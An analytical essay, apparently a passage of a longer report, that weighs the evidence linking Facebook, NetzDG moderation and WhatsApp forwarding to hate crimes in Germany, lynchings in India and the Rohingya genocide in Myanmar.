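According to Techdirt, the statistician Dean Eckles complained that the 2018 draft included robustness checks for the correlations but not for the outages. The 2019 draft includes some for the outages. One uses a broader definition of an outage that covers more than 1,200 municipality-weeks. The results are similar, although even that many municipality-weeks would normally contain only about eight incidents. In the summary of the 2019 draft, outages "fully undo" the correlation. The published summary omits that phrase but still uses outages to establish causality. It also includes a finding that right-wing posts contained narrower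 and more loaded content than news reports, which fits the idea of an echo chamber.

Müller and Schwarz think Facebook spreads hostility that has other sources, such as local xenophobia, and pushes some people who were already close to violence into committing it. They write in the draft that they "do not claim" social media causes these crimes "out of thin air". Schwarz told Deutsche Welle, in *A new study suggest that Facebook fuels hate crimes*, that their research could not separate the AfD's page from other social media. The weekly count of posts is therefore best understood as an indicator of what was circulating, and deleting that one page might have achieved little.

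### A law against slow deletion

Unlike an outage, Germany's Network Enforcement Act, known as NetzDG, left people online but had platforms remove some of what they read. It became law in October 2017, and its penalties took effect on 1 January 2018. A platform with more than two million users in Germany could be fined up to €50 million if it failed to remove hateful content within 24 hours of a user's report. Twitter received almost 500,000 reports in 2018 and removed at least 50,000 tweets.

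Müller and Schwarz, the economists who wrote the Facebook study, also wrote a working paper on the law with Rafael Jiménez Durán, which they have revised several times. The 2023 version found that the toxicity of refugee-related tweets by far-right users fell by 4 per cent. The February 2024 version (Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz, 2024) put the fall at 5 per cent for AfD followers, compared with other Twitter users, and at 19 per cent for the quarter of users whose tweets had been the most toxic before the law.

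The 19 per cent is probably inflated. These users were selected because their earlier tweets had scored high. Extreme scores are partly due to chance, so the group's average would have fallen somewhat after the selection period even without the law. The comparison with AfD followers doesn't have this problem, because it selects people by whom they follow.

Even the larger drop is a modest change in tone. Jiménez Durán and colleagues illustrate it with two sentences that make the same demand. "Refugee scum must be removed from Germany" scores 0.92, and "These refugees should get out of Germany" scores 0.84. The most toxic users and the AfD followers both posted more about refugees after the law than before.

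To see whether violence fell too, Jiménez Durán and colleagues compared municipalities before and after the law, using 10,080 incidents from 2016 to 2019. Before the law, trends were similar in places with many and few AfD Facebook users. Afterwards, incidents fell more in places with many such users, and the difference lasted for the two years they studied. They report a 1 per cent reduction for each standard deviation of AfD users per person. Their estimates have changed little between versions. In the first, Schwarz, Jiménez Durán and Müller (2022) estimated a reduction of 0.8 percentage points. They found no significant reduction in crimes such as theft and drug offences, which hate speech should not affect.

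The 1 per cent figure may well be too low because of how incidents were measured. The preferred estimate is −0.009 on a transformed scale (the inverse hyperbolic sine), where the average before the law was 0.12. Differences on this scale are close to percentages only when the counts are large, and most municipalities had no incidents in most quarters. Dividing 0.009 by 0.12 instead gives a reduction of 7 or 8 per cent. A reduction that large would be harder to explain by the fall in toxicity. In the earlier study, a one standard deviation increase in AfD users raised the probability of an incident by only about 10 per cent, so a 5 per cent fall in toxicity would have removed most of Facebook's effect. That would mean either that the platforms deleted the posts that mattered most or that something else was also reducing attacks in these places.

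### The national estimate

To estimate how many attacks the law prevented nationwide, which comparing municipalities cannot show, Jiménez Durán and colleagues used a synthetic control. This is a weighted average of other countries, with weights chosen to match Germany's record before the law. The estimated effect is the gap between Germany and this average afterwards. Using data from 2009 to 2020 and a pool of 21 countries, they estimated that Germany had 0.03 fewer hate crimes per 10,000 inhabitants each year, or about 250 fewer a year nationwide. This figure covers violent hate crimes against all groups, including refugees.

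They repeated the calculation as though each of the other countries had passed the law instead. The resulting p-value is 0.045, or 1 in 22, the lowest that a ranking of 22 countries can produce. A similar analysis of homicides found no clear effect. Lithuania makes up 55 per cent of the synthetic Germany, which is odd because Germany has nearly thirty times as many people, but removing Lithuania did not change the results.

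The possibility that hate crime would have fallen anyway is harder to dismiss. Germany had an unusual surge of refugees and of attacks on them, and hate crime is likely to fall faster after such a surge than in an average of countries that had none. The synthetic control can match the surge in past numbers without matching its cause. The figure of 250 is therefore rough and could easily be too high.

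The comparison between municipalities is less open to rival explanations. Refugee arrivals had slowed considerably after the European Union's deal with Turkey in March 2016, a year and a half before the law. If attacks were just returning to normal in hostile places, they should have fallen faster where many people voted for the AfD. Jiménez Durán and colleagues found that they fell less in those places. Any rival explanation has to account for why attacks fell more where there were more AfD Facebook users but not where there were more AfD voters, which rules out many of the obvious ones.

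### Who counted the attacks

Two advocacy groups, the Amadeu Antonio Foundation and Pro Asyl, compiled the list of incidents used in both German studies. About three-quarters of the incidents in the later study came from police data that the government released in answer to parliamentary questions. Müller and Schwarz checked 100 random entries in the earlier data and found that each matched its source.

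Gaps in the list are a bigger concern than deliberate misreporting. The list contained 3,335 incidents for the 26 months around the height of the crisis, or about 128 a month. The version for 2016 to 2019 contained 210 a month, even though most of that period came after the peak, so record-keeping had probably improved. This doesn't bias the results if it improved equally everywhere, because both studies remove nationwide changes. It would matter if police or activists had become more thorough in places with many AfD users, but in the later study that would have hidden the law's effect rather than exaggerated it.

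Most of the incidents were also minor by the standards of communal violence. In the later data, 78 per cent were damage to property (including graffiti on refugee homes), 17 per cent were assaults and fewer than 2 per cent were arson. The law's effect was strongest for assaults and miscellaneous damage to property, and people are unlikely to have invented many of the assaults.

### Evidence from elsewhere

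The finding that NetzDG reduced online hate has some independent support. A 2021 study by Andres and Slivko, cited by Jiménez Durán and colleagues, compared Twitter users in Germany with those in Austria, which had no such law at the time. It found about 2.5 per cent fewer hateful tweets a month on migration and religion in Germany.

The evidence for the offline effect is less independent. Jiménez Durán and colleagues cite a 2019 study of Russia by Bursztyn and co-authors, which linked social media to hate crime and found signs that it helped attackers coordinate. They also cite American research connecting Twitter with hate crimes, including Cao, Lindo and Zhong's study of Trump's "Chinese virus" tweets. But Müller and Schwarz wrote one of the main American studies as well as both German ones. An independent team's reanalysis of the German outages would be more valuable than another paper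 from the same group.

Müller and Schwarz also cite a result in the other direction, from research by Dahl and DellaVigna on violent films. Such films can make people more aggressive in a laboratory, but in practice they reduced violent crime because they gave potential offenders something else to do. Facebook could likewise keep some people at home. The outage results suggest that this effect is smaller than the harm from what people read there, at least for attacks on refugees.

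In *Online Hate Speech, Offline Harm, and the Case for Content Moderation* (2025), Müller and Schwarz argue that moderation rules should be narrow and follow existing law. They also suggest that language models could soften hateful posts instead of deleting them. Softening should help prevent violence if a post's tone is what makes it dangerous, but if people act on the belief that refugees are a threat, a politely worded version could have the same effect as the original.

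### From small attacks to large ones

Neither German study estimates an effect on deaths or tail events. One of the larger incidents of the period took place in Bautzen, a town in eastern Germany. According to Schwitter and Liebe (2023), arsonists attacked a planned refugee hostel there in February 2016, demonstrations followed over the summer, and one night in September about 80 right-wing extremists clashed with 15 to 20 young refugees. This sequence doesn't show how often small attacks lead to a large one, because many towns had small attacks and Bautzen was picked out for its riot.

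Drawing conclusions about large attacks from small ones requires an assumption about how they are related. In October 2015 a firefighter in the town of Altena set fire to a house where several Syrian refugees lived, and later said that he had wanted to scare them away. Some deadly attacks may be ordinary attacks like this one that happen to go worse. If so, deadly attacks should increase in proportion to ordinary ones, and a tenth more fires would mean roughly a tenth more fatal fires. This reasoning matters most for arson, where the evidence conflicts. The 2019 draft linked Facebook to arson. The later NetzDG study found no effect on arson, but with only 153 cases it could easily have missed an effect.

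There is little sign that NetzDG worked by shifting attitudes, although a shift across the population would increase extreme acts by more than milder ones. Jiménez Durán and colleagues used a German household survey to follow the same people from 2016 to 2018, and found that social media users did not become friendlier to refugees compared with non-users. The same was true among AfD supporters.

Coordination, which a threshold model would need, has somewhat better support. The law's estimated effect was twice as large for incidents with several attackers as for incidents with one. However, this result uses only the 9 per cent of incidents for which the researchers could establish the number of attackers. Group attacks also appear to have been more common than lone attacks in that subset, so the proportional effect may not have been larger. A few people finding each other on Facebook and damaging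 a hostel is also very different from a crowd killing people.

The 2021 attack on the US Capitol allows a more direct test because it was a single large event. In *Social Media vs. Democracy* (2026), Müller, Schwarz and Shen use differences in Twitter use that they argue are close to random, and find that exposure to Twitter predicts participation in the attack. Trump's tweets questioning the election were followed by bursts of "Stop the Steal" activity. After Twitter deleted Trump's account, his supporters posted fewer toxic messages, but their private beliefs about the election hardly changed, much as German attitudes hardly changed after NetzDG.

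Here too, some of the content was not minor, because it came from a sitting president. Organisation also mattered. *What triggered January 6?*, a podcast about research by Sonin, Van Dijcke and Wright, reports that disproportionately many people travelled to Washington from places with a chapter of the Proud Boys, a far-right group, and from places where many people used Parler, a social network popular on the far right. Both studies help explain where the crowd came from, but neither shows whether a smaller crowd would still have broken in.

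## India, 2017–2018: WhatsApp rumours and lynchings

On the morning of Sunday 1 July 2018, five men got off a bus near Rainpada, a hamlet of about a thousand people in the western Indian state of Maharashtra. They belonged to the Nath Panthi Davari Gosavi, a nomadic group who live mostly on alms, and had travelled about 300 miles for the weekly market. According to the police, one of them offered a biscuit to a nine-year-old girl. Villagers took the men for child kidnappers, and by about noon a mob had beaten all five to death.

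For weeks, people in the area had been receiving videos about kidnapping gangs on WhatsApp, Facebook's messaging app, which had more than 200 million users in India. Similar rumours preceded dozens of other killings across the country in 2017 and 2018. The messages came from friends and relatives, many of whom meant them as warnings to parents, whereas RTLM spoke for the people in power in Rwanda.

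### From message to mob

BuzzFeed News' *Vicious Rumors Spread Like Wildfire On WhatsApp* and an account from the Pulitzer Center describe the rumour and videos that had spread around Rainpada. The rumour was that gangs were roaming the district to steal children and sell their organs. One video showed photographs of rows of dead children while a man warned in Hindi about outsiders. The photographs were real, but the children had died in a 2013 chemical attack on the Syrian town of Ghouta. Another clip, 34 seconds long, ended with an instruction to share it in all WhatsApp groups.

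Such material was easy to adapt to a new place. Banaji and Bhat, in *WhatsApp Vigilantes*, a London School of Economics (LSE) study, found that messages about kidnappers kept the same themes from state to state while the text or voiceover changed. Some were fake bulletins from the local police. In Assam, in the north-east, people identified the kidnapper with the *xopadhora*, a child-snatcher from local folklore. DW's *Social media fuels mob attacks in India* (2018) reports that a crowd there beat two young men to death in June 2018 while one pleaded that he was Assamese.

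The rumour reached Rainpada residents who had no smartphones. Young people who had left for the cities forwarded the videos to groups for their home villages, and from there the rumour spread by word of mouth. Sakharam Pawar, a village council member who cannot read and owned a basic Nokia, heard about the kidnappers from neighbours and their children. In a hamlet six miles away, some parents had stopped working in the fields to avoid leaving their children alone, and others kept their children out of school. This fits a population shift, in which fear rises everywhere and most people respond in milder ways than killing.

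The attack itself looked more like the work of a threshold crowd. A 22-year-old student stopped the five men and questioned them, and others joined in. When Pawar arrived, about 40 people were beating the men and a few hundred were cheering. He and a few others got the victims to the council office and locked them inside. Over the next 40 minutes the crowd outside grew into the thousands, then broke down the door. *Death by Social Media* (Khanna, Ghadyalpatil and Das, 2018) puts its size at more than 3,500, over three times the hamlet's population. Each new arrival may have emboldened the next, but the crowd could also have grown because the news was spreading, as dozens of people were filming the beating and posting it to WhatsApp groups.

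The nearest police were 10 to 25 miles away, depending on the report. They set out just after 11, about an hour and a half after Pawar first heard the commotion, and took almost an hour to arrive. In the southern state of Telangana, Scroll.in reports that a villager's call to the police saved a labourer whom a mob was already beating. But at Murki, two weeks after Rainpada, a mob killed a software engineer even though officers were on the scene. According to the security company Sophos, one inspector had his leg broken and five other policemen suffered head injuries.

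The evidence that WhatsApp messages prompted the killings at Rainpada is fairly good but has weaknesses. The local police chief said that 26 of the 28 people arrested were aged 20 to 25 and used the app, but that was probably true of many young men in the district, and the police identified suspects from phone footage. BuzzFeed News reported that every suspect had admitted to the attack and blamed the videos, but the jailer told the Pulitzer Center's reporter that they all denied taking part. Their lawyers also had an obvious reason to present them as frightened parents and neighbours. Still, it is hard to see why a biscuit would have led to an attack in a village that had not heard about kidnappers.

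### How many people died

Nobody kept an official tally, so all the figures come from news reports. *Child-Lifting Rumours* (Saldanha, Rajput and Hazare, 2018), from the data journalism site IndiaSpend, gives the most widely quoted figures, 33 people killed in 69 mob attacks between January 2017 and early July 2018. The BBC's *Social media rumours in India* found 31 people killed in 23 incidents over two years. BuzzFeed News counted 29 deaths in 16 lynchings from May 2018 alone.

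| Count | What it includes | Period | Incidents | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saldanha and colleagues | Reported mob attacks over child-kidnapping rumours, fatal or not | January 2017 to 5 July 2018 | 69 | 33 |
| BBC | Fatal attacks over social media rumours, each confirmed by several outlets | Two years to July 2018 | 23 | 31 |
| BuzzFeed News | Lynchings that officials blamed on WhatsApp misinformation | From May 2018 | 16 | 29 |

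The first two counts are more consistent than they seem, because most of the 69 attacks killed nobody and the BBC left out attacks without a death. The BBC's method was also stricter. Its researchers searched more than 30 million English-language articles, narrowed them to 6,000 incidents and then looked for confirmation from at least two further sources, one of them a wire agency where possible. Both counts will have missed attacks that only local-language papers covered. The counts probably contain small errors too. Business Standard (2018), which carried the IndiaSpend analysis, gives 11 deaths for 2017 and 24 for 2018, a total of 35 rather than 33.

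Sophos reported that at least 18 of the 69 incidents had a specific link to WhatsApp. This figure counts attacks in connection with which somebody mentioned the app, so it does not show that 26 per cent were attributable to WhatsApp. The number of attacks that followed WhatsApp messages could be much higher, because reporters seldom know how a rumour reached a village. But some attacks that followed a message might have happened without it.

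The counts do show that the violence was concentrated in time. Twenty of the 23 fatal incidents the BBC counted fell between April and July 2018, and they were spread over many states. Independent incidents would not cluster like this. Yet the rumours reached an enormous number of people, and almost all the places they reached had no deaths.

### A warning without an author

When a WhatsApp user forwarded a video, the recipient saw who had sent it but not who had made it. Before WhatsApp tightened its rules, a user could forward a message to as many as 256 chats at once, and a group could have up to 256 members. ISAS's *Mob Lynchings in India* (2018), a briefing from a Singapore research institute, notes that people had forwarded many of the suspected messages to several groups of more than 100 members each.

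With no author to judge, people judged the sender. Banaji and Bhat's interviewees told them repeatedly that they accepted even implausible messages from someone they trusted, and that respect for the sender often stopped them from reporting a message they doubted. Open disagreement seems to be rare. Garimella, Cintaqia and colleagues (2024), in *Global Patterns of Viral Content on WhatsApp*, collected 604 viral messages from the phones of 31 men in a village in Jharkhand, an eastern state with frequent mob violence. More than a quarter of the messages contained misinformation, and group members hardly ever challenged it. (All the participants were Hindu, so the groups used by the village's Muslims are missing.)

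The most damaging clip came from a child-safety film that a marketing firm made in 2016 for Roshni Helpline, a Pakistani charity. In the film, a man on a motorbike snatches a boy from a street in Karachi, then brings him back and holds up a banner about how quickly a child can disappear. Someone cut the ending, and the shortened clip was linked to seven deaths in Jharkhand in 2017. Karen Rebelo of the fact-checking site Boom exposed the edit that May. A year later the clip spread again without her correction, now with a caption that placed the kidnapping in Bangalore, and the BBC estimates that the mobs it set off killed ten people.

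WhatsApp could not remove the clip because it encrypts messages end to end, so only the sender and recipients can read them. India's government wanted the company to trace rumours to their source, but WhatsApp refused, saying this would undermine encryption. In 2021 India adopted rules requiring large messaging services to identify a message's first sender when officially ordered to, and WhatsApp challenged them in court. Tracing might deter people who fabricate videos, but it would do little to stop the thousands of parents who share them in good faith.

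Each of those forwards was a small content harm. The usual harm from a false warning is that a child misses school, and a parent who is unsure whether it is true may reasonably prefer to share it. But according to a summary from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2019), the legal scholar Chinmayi Arun's article *On WhatsApp, Rumours, and Lynchings* (Economic & Political Weekly, 2019) distinguishes disinformation from incitement to violence and argues that the rumours behind the lynchings belong with incitement.

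That description is fair for a clip that tells villagers to catch and punish kidnappers, but it fits a plain warning less well. Footage that was a public service in Karachi was dangerous in a village that had already spent weeks worrying about strangers, so a reviewer would have needed to know about the village as well as the message. Arun's distinction is useful because it shifts attention from whether a message is false to what people are likely to do about it.

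### Inexperienced users or existing prejudice

Early coverage mostly blamed the combination of a fast medium and people who were new to it. In *Mobs are killing people in India based on false rumors*, a PBS report (Kelkar, 2018), the journalist Annie Gowen called digital illiteracy the biggest problem. A senior police official in Maharashtra complained more bluntly of "a smartphone and an idiot holding it". Rainpada fits this account well. Only 63 per cent of people in the surrounding region could read or write, cheap mobile data had just arrived, and for many villagers WhatsApp was practically the whole internet.

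Banaji and Bhat reject this as a general explanation. Between November 2018 and August 2019, their team spoke to about 275 WhatsApp users through 65 in-depth interviews and 16 focus groups in Karnataka, Madhya Pradesh, Maharashtra and Uttar Pradesh, in places ranging from villages to the largest cities. They also interviewed 10 experts and looked at more than 1,000 pieces of content that users had chosen to share. They conclude that people spread most of the misinformation behind lynch mobs out of prejudice and ideology rather than ignorance. They describe the typical spreader as a technically competent Hindu man of upper or middle caste. Lower-caste, Muslim and rural users with less technical skill were less likely to forward such material.

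But this conclusion is mainly about different killings. Much of India's mob violence in these years targeted Muslims and Dalits (people at the bottom of the caste system) over accusations of killing or smuggling cows, which many Hindus regard as sacred. Banaji and Bhat cite 127 such incidents since 2012, with 302 victims. They say nearly the opposite about kidnapping rumours, which people forwarded because they mistrusted strangers in general and trusted the sender or the group, rather than out of ideology. They also found no clear pattern in the religion or caste of attackers and victims. Writers who use the study to show that prejudice caused the "WhatsApp lynchings" are therefore overstating its findings.

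The method has limits as well. Local organisations and contacts helped to find the interviewees, who were explaining why they forwarded messages, not why they joined a mob. Interviews of this kind can reveal motives but cannot show how much violence each motive caused. WhatsApp also funded the research through a grant, and the finding that people have overestimated the technology's role suits the company. (The study is hardly gentle with WhatsApp, though, and asks for many changes to the app.)

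The list of victims supports a mix of the two explanations. The Nath Panthi Davari Gosavi have long faced ostracism. The Hindu reported another attack in Maharashtra that year, in which a mob of 300 killed two men from the Pardhi, also a nomadic community, after rumours about robbers. Low status probably made such people easier to suspect and to kill. Yet mobs also killed the engineer at Murki and the two men from Assam's largest city. During another wave of rumours, Alt News reported attacks on telecom workers, and villagers chased health officials who had come to spray against dengue. The common factor was that the people targeted were strangers to the villagers.

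Tolerance of vigilantes, the other half of the prejudice explanation, applies more directly to kidnapping rumours. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, calls the deaths a tragedy but suggests that the normalisation of vigilante violence may be even more frightening. India's Supreme Court condemned the lynchings that July as "horrendous acts of mobocracy". People at Rainpada filmed themselves and one another committing murder, which suggests they thought they had little to hide. But the police made arrests within days, and most of the village's men fled.

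People can also use vigilantism to hide other motives. Vardhan (2020), in *What lynchings sparked by rumours of child lifting tell us*, describes an attack in Madhya Pradesh in which a mob killed one man and injured five. The labourers accused of starting the rumour owed the victims money. Vardhan treats this as an exception, because in most cases the people who spread such rumours had nothing to gain.

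### What the app added

Kidnapping panics are much older than smartphones. In Guatemala in 1994, a crowd beat an American tourist into a coma after rumours that foreigners were stealing children for their organs. Arun points out that India is "no stranger to the rumour", and that rumour and information technology both played a part in several rounds of communal violence there in the previous decade. BuzzFeed News cites reports of more than 2,000 lynchings in India between 2000 and 2012, or over 150 a year. If that is roughly right, the 33 deaths in 18 months were a small addition to a large existing problem.

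Timing is part of the evidence that WhatsApp had a real effect. Saldanha and colleagues found one mob attack over child-kidnapping rumours before 2017, in 2012, and then 69 in a year and a half. In late 2016 the mobile company Jio began giving away unlimited data, which forced rivals to cut prices and brought video to villages that had never had it. The attack counts probably exaggerate the increase, because journalists look harder for a type of attack once it has become a national story. But the increase would be large even if they had missed most of the earlier attacks.

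The rumour also reached places that had no version of it before, which suggests that phones helped spread it. Scroll.in notes that a child-snatcher exists in the folklore of some regions, where a panic might have started even without phones. Mobs also formed in western and southern India, where police officials knew of no such figure and people used the local word for a thief. However, a report republished by the Centre for Internet & Society observes that the states with lynchings were also among those with the most actual child abductions. Real fear of kidnapping could have led people both to share the videos and to attack strangers, which may explain some of the link between sharing and violence.

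None of these comparisons is as strong as those based on the hills in Rwanda or the internet outages in Germany. India had 130 internet shutdowns in 2018 by early December, but they are a poor substitute because the authorities impose them where they expect trouble or have just had it, as they did around Rainpada for 24 hours after the killings. Comparing places with and without shutdowns would mostly show where the trouble was.

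WhatsApp most likely turned what might have been a few local panics into one that covered much of the country within months. Once a rumour reached a village, neighbours could spread it without the app, and old attitudes to outsiders also contributed much to the violence. The counts cover killings linked to the rumours, so nearly all the deaths in them are attributable to the rumours. The share attributable to WhatsApp is unknown, though the jump after 2016 makes it hard to believe that it was small.

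### Slowing the forwards

WhatsApp could not read the messages, so it made them harder to spread. In July 2018 it began labelling forwarded messages. On 20 July, after the government threatened to treat the company as an abettor of the violence, it announced a test that would let Indian users forward a message to only five chats at once. It also removed a button for quickly forwarding photos and videos, according to The Globe Post (2018). MIT Technology Review's *Limiting message forwarding on WhatsApp helped slow disinformation* reports that the limit elsewhere fell from 256 chats to 20, and became five worldwide in January 2019. In April 2020, during the Covid-19 pandemic, WhatsApp began limiting users to one chat at a time when forwarding a message that had already passed through a chain of five or more forwards.

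WhatsApp's figures suggest that users forwarded much less after it introduced limits. The International Institute of Communications' *WhatsApp limits message forwarding* reports that forwards fell by 25 per cent after the five-chat limit. Highly forwarded messages fell by 70 per cent after the stricter rule of 2020, according to TechYes' *WhatsApp says its forwarding limits have cut the spread of viral messages*. Nobody outside the company can check these numbers, and because messages are encrypted, even WhatsApp does not know how much of the drop was in harmful messages.

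A forwarding cap might stop most messages and still let a frightening one spread. In a large sample of Indian WhatsApp groups, the median size was 104 people, so someone who forwards a video to five such groups reaches about 500 people. If more than one in 500 of them does the same, the reproduction number is above 1 and the video keeps spreading. The critical rate is about one in 2,000 with a cap of 20 chats, and about one in 100 with a cap of one. These rough estimates ignore people who belong to several of the groups. A dull message will die out under the stricter caps, but a video of dead children with instructions for parents to share it may not.

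In *Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?*, Melo, Vieira and colleagues (2019) reached a similar conclusion with a more careful model. They joined public political groups in Brazil, India and Indonesia around elections and mapped which groups shared members. The Indian network had 5,839 groups and 362,739 users. They then simulated a message spreading like an infection, in which each user who saw it had some chance of forwarding it to a limited number of groups. Compared with the original limit of 256, low limits delayed the spread by up to two orders of magnitude, so a message that would have spread in an hour could take days. But highly viral content still reached the whole network quickly.

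Delaying a message can work as well as blocking it if people lose interest in the meantime. Of the images that Melo and colleagues tracked in more than one group, 80 per cent lasted no more than two days. Kidnapping videos were among the exceptions. The rumour circulated around Rainpada for weeks, and the Karachi clip was still causing deaths a year after Boom had debunked it. The model covers public political groups full of strangers, and the Indian groups showed signs of automated spam, so its estimates of how fast messages spread probably do not apply to a village group.

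More recent data show that harmful messages still travel far under the limits. The sample of groups in the arithmetic above comes from *Structural Dynamics of Harmful Content Dissemination on WhatsApp* (Liu, Rahimian and Garimella, 2025). For the study, users in Uttar Pradesh donated more than 5 million messages sent between October 2023 and June 2024. A fact-checker labelled about 2,000 pieces of content that WhatsApp had marked as "forwarded many times". Liu and colleagues then used the times at which content appeared in different groups to estimate how far each type had spread.

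They found that misinformation, hate speech and propaganda reached nearly twice as many people as other viral messages. Their headline figure, about five times as many, comes from an unfair comparison with normal messages, because they had picked the harmful messages from among those that were already viral. Both figures depend on reconstructing whole chains from roughly 2 per cent of the groups. All the data come from after the limits, so they can't be used to estimate how much worse things would have been without the limits.

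Determined users can also get round the rules. In *Don't Break the Chain*, Melo, Hoseini and colleagues (2024) studied about 10 million messages in Brazilian political groups and found that people could easily share media beyond the limits. WhatsApp had failed to put the "forwarded many times" label on 59 per cent of the duplicated content that should have carried it. Few phones around Rainpada showed the labels in 2018, because young people there copied apps from phone to phone instead of downloading them. When BuzzFeed News checked a dozen handsets, only one had the latest version of WhatsApp.

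Friction is a valuable safeguard because nobody has to decide which messages are dangerous. Its main drawback is that it therefore slows real warnings as much as false ones. It is weakest at the final step, because a man working in the city can reach his village's group with a single forward, which even the strictest cap allows. The cap can still make the video less likely to reach him. Banaji and Bhat recommended going further and limiting all forwards to one group at a time, at least during elections and other tense periods. They also suggested a warning feature for rumours that might lead to violence.

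### Whether the killings fell

Attacks over kidnapping rumours became much less frequent after July 2018. IndiaSpend had counted 61 in just over six months of that year. In 2019 Scroll.in reported a database total of 87 attacks and 44 deaths since 2012. If the two counts are comparable, there had been only about 17 further attacks in roughly a year. Gaon Connection's *Child-lifters don't exist, say the police. So, why these mob lynchings?* cites a higher IndiaSpend figure of 106 incidents between 2017 and 2019, which would mean 37 more, still far below the earlier rate. (It also gives only 35 deaths in total. That leaves two deaths after early July 2018, fewer than the number killed at Murki and in the city of Patna alone.)

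The forwarding limits may not have caused the fall. The violence had just peaked, and such panics tend to fade on their own. WhatsApp also ran newspaper and radio campaigns during the same months. Police around Rainpada arrested suspects, put warnings on local television and set up a hierarchy of WhatsApp groups so they could send corrections to every village. A student theatre troupe toured the district with a play about rumours. The Wire reports that the Supreme Court ordered every district to appoint an officer to prevent mob violence. Because so many measures started at almost the same time, it is impossible to separate their effects using national totals.

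The limits did not end the attacks. Patna, the capital of Bihar, had five in the summer of 2019, with three deaths, when the cap of five had been in force in India for about a year. Bihar had only one recorded attack of this kind before that, in 2012. The killing that Vardhan describes took place in early 2020. The counts stop around then, and one of the main public trackers of hate crime in India had already gone offline in 2019. Liu and colleagues' data extend the record of what people share into 2024, but there is no matching series of deaths. It is therefore unknown whether the stricter limit of 2020 saved anyone, although a measure with so few drawbacks would not need to prevent many killings to be worthwhile.

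## Myanmar and Ethiopia: Facebook, mass killing and the lawsuits that followed

The Rohingya are a largely Muslim minority from western Myanmar, where most people are Buddhists. The state had long denied most of them citizenship and restricted their marriages and births. On 25 August 2017 a Rohingya armed group, the Arakan Rohingya Salvation Army (ARSA), attacked police and army posts. The army responded with what it called clearance operations in northern Rakhine State. Soldiers shot villagers, raped women and burned people in their houses, and some civilians joined in. They killed at least 10,000 people and destroyed about 392 villages in whole or in part, according to *The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained*, a guide to a court judgment on these events. More than 700,000 people fled to Bangladesh.

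Myanmar has become the standard example of social media contributing to genocide. Most people online there used Facebook, which for years had carried posts describing the Rohingya as dangerous foreigners. But an army led the violence, unlike in India, where the lynch mobs mostly formed on the spot.

### Nearly everyone online used Facebook

In the early 2010s a SIM card in Myanmar could cost almost $1,000. By early 2014 the price was just over $1, as Schissler reports in *Beyond Hate Speech and Misinformation* (2024). Within a year nearly 60 per cent of the population owned a mobile phone, and by 2016 more than 80 per cent did. Estimates of how many phone owners actively used Facebook range from 35 to 85 per cent. Messaging apps were popular too, but few people used Twitter or Instagram.

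Two Rohingya women later sued Meta, Facebook's parent company, in California. Their allegations appear in *Doe 1 v. Meta Platforms* (2026), a ruling by the Ninth Circuit, the US federal appeals court for the western states. The women say that Meta arranged for phones sold in Myanmar to come with Facebook already installed, but hired too few competent moderators to check what people posted. Users could post in Burmese, but the tool for reporting harmful posts was only in English.

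The women also blame the way Facebook ranked posts. The judges illustrated this claim with two imaginary posts, one giving a recipe for a Rohingya fish curry and the other falsely claiming that the Rohingya are conspiring to harm Buddhists. Angry readers share the second post and argue underneath it, so Facebook shows it to more people, who do the same. Its author enjoys the attention and writes more conspiracy posts instead of recipes. In 2022 Amnesty International also argued that Facebook's systems had promoted violence against the Rohingya, and that Meta owed them reparations.

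Ranking of this kind could have a large effect on posts that were already spreading well. If, because of the ranking, each share led to an average of 0.9 further shares instead of 0.8, the average chain would double from 5 shares to 10. These numbers are only illustrative. To measure the actual effect, researchers would need Meta's records of what it showed to whom in Myanmar and an estimate of what people would have seen under a different ranking.

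Official assessments have been fairly vague about the size of Facebook's effect. A UN fact-finding mission reported in September 2018 that Facebook had played a "significant" role. People often quote a stronger word, "determining", which Schissler traces to a Reuters story from that March, before the mission published its detailed findings. The mission also called for an independent examination of how far Facebook posts had led to real violence.

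Facebook commissioned an assessment from the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility, which wrote in October 2018 that posts "have been linked to offline violence". Facebook accepted that it had not done enough to stop people from using the site to incite violence. This admission does not establish how many people would have lived if Facebook had done more.

### The army's hidden pages

The UN created the Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar (IIMM) to collect evidence of serious crimes for use in court. In 2024 it published an analysis of 43 Facebook pages, *Anti-Rohingya Hate Speech on Facebook*. Its investigators found thousands of hateful posts made on these pages between July and December 2017, many of them presenting the Rohingya as a threat to Buddhism and to Myanmar's other ethnic groups.

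The pages belonged to a single network with clear ties to the army. They often shared creators, administrators or editors, and many posted from the same IP addresses, the numbers that identify an internet connection. The same material often appeared on several pages, sometimes within minutes.

A person who followed a few of these pages would have seen what looked like several independent sources agreeing. This could be an effective way to spread a belief that people accept only after hearing it from several others, as in a complex contagion. Moderators who review posts one at a time can also easily miss the coordination, because it is visible only across pages.

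Meta removed all 43 pages in August 2018, a year after the operation began. It removed six for involvement in human rights violations and the other 37 for misrepresenting who was behind them, which Meta calls coordinated inauthentic behaviour. A rule against such behaviour lets the company remove a network without finding a violation in each post, which partly solves the problem that Facebook's task force later had with Stop the Steal groups. But the rule depends on a hidden organiser, so it would not apply to thousands of people who sincerely believed the same claims and shared them under their own names.

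The IIMM analysis is strong evidence that the army spread hate speech, but it provides much less evidence about the effects of that speech. Only 55 of the 184 days it covers came before ARSA's attacks. Later posts may have helped sustain or excuse the operation, but they cannot have triggered it. The investigators also studied only pages that Meta had already selected for removal, so their results do not show what proportion of all anti-Rohingya content came from the army.

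### An army or its public

Accounts of Facebook's role in Myanmar often merge two pathways to violence. In the aggregate pathway, many ordinary users share hostile claims, and attitudes across the population shift until violence against the Rohingya seems acceptable. More civilians are then willing to join an attack, and fewer people object to one. In the other pathway, the army has already decided to act and uses Facebook to win support. Its soldiers have weapons and orders, so they could have attacked the same villages without Facebook.

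The army's earlier campaigns suggest that it did not need Facebook to expel the Rohingya. It drove roughly 200,000 of them into Bangladesh in 1978 and about 250,000 in the early 1990s, when hardly anyone in Myanmar had a telephone. The 2017 operation was far deadlier, but it followed attacks by an armed group, and the army would probably have responded harshly to those even without Facebook.

The civilians who took part are the best place to look for the effect of ordinary users' posts. The International Court of Justice found that Myanmar did nothing to restrain these civilians. No one seems to have surveyed them as Straus did in his interviews in Rwandan prisons, so it is hard to know whether they acted because of what they had read, because soldiers told them to, or because they wanted their neighbours' land.

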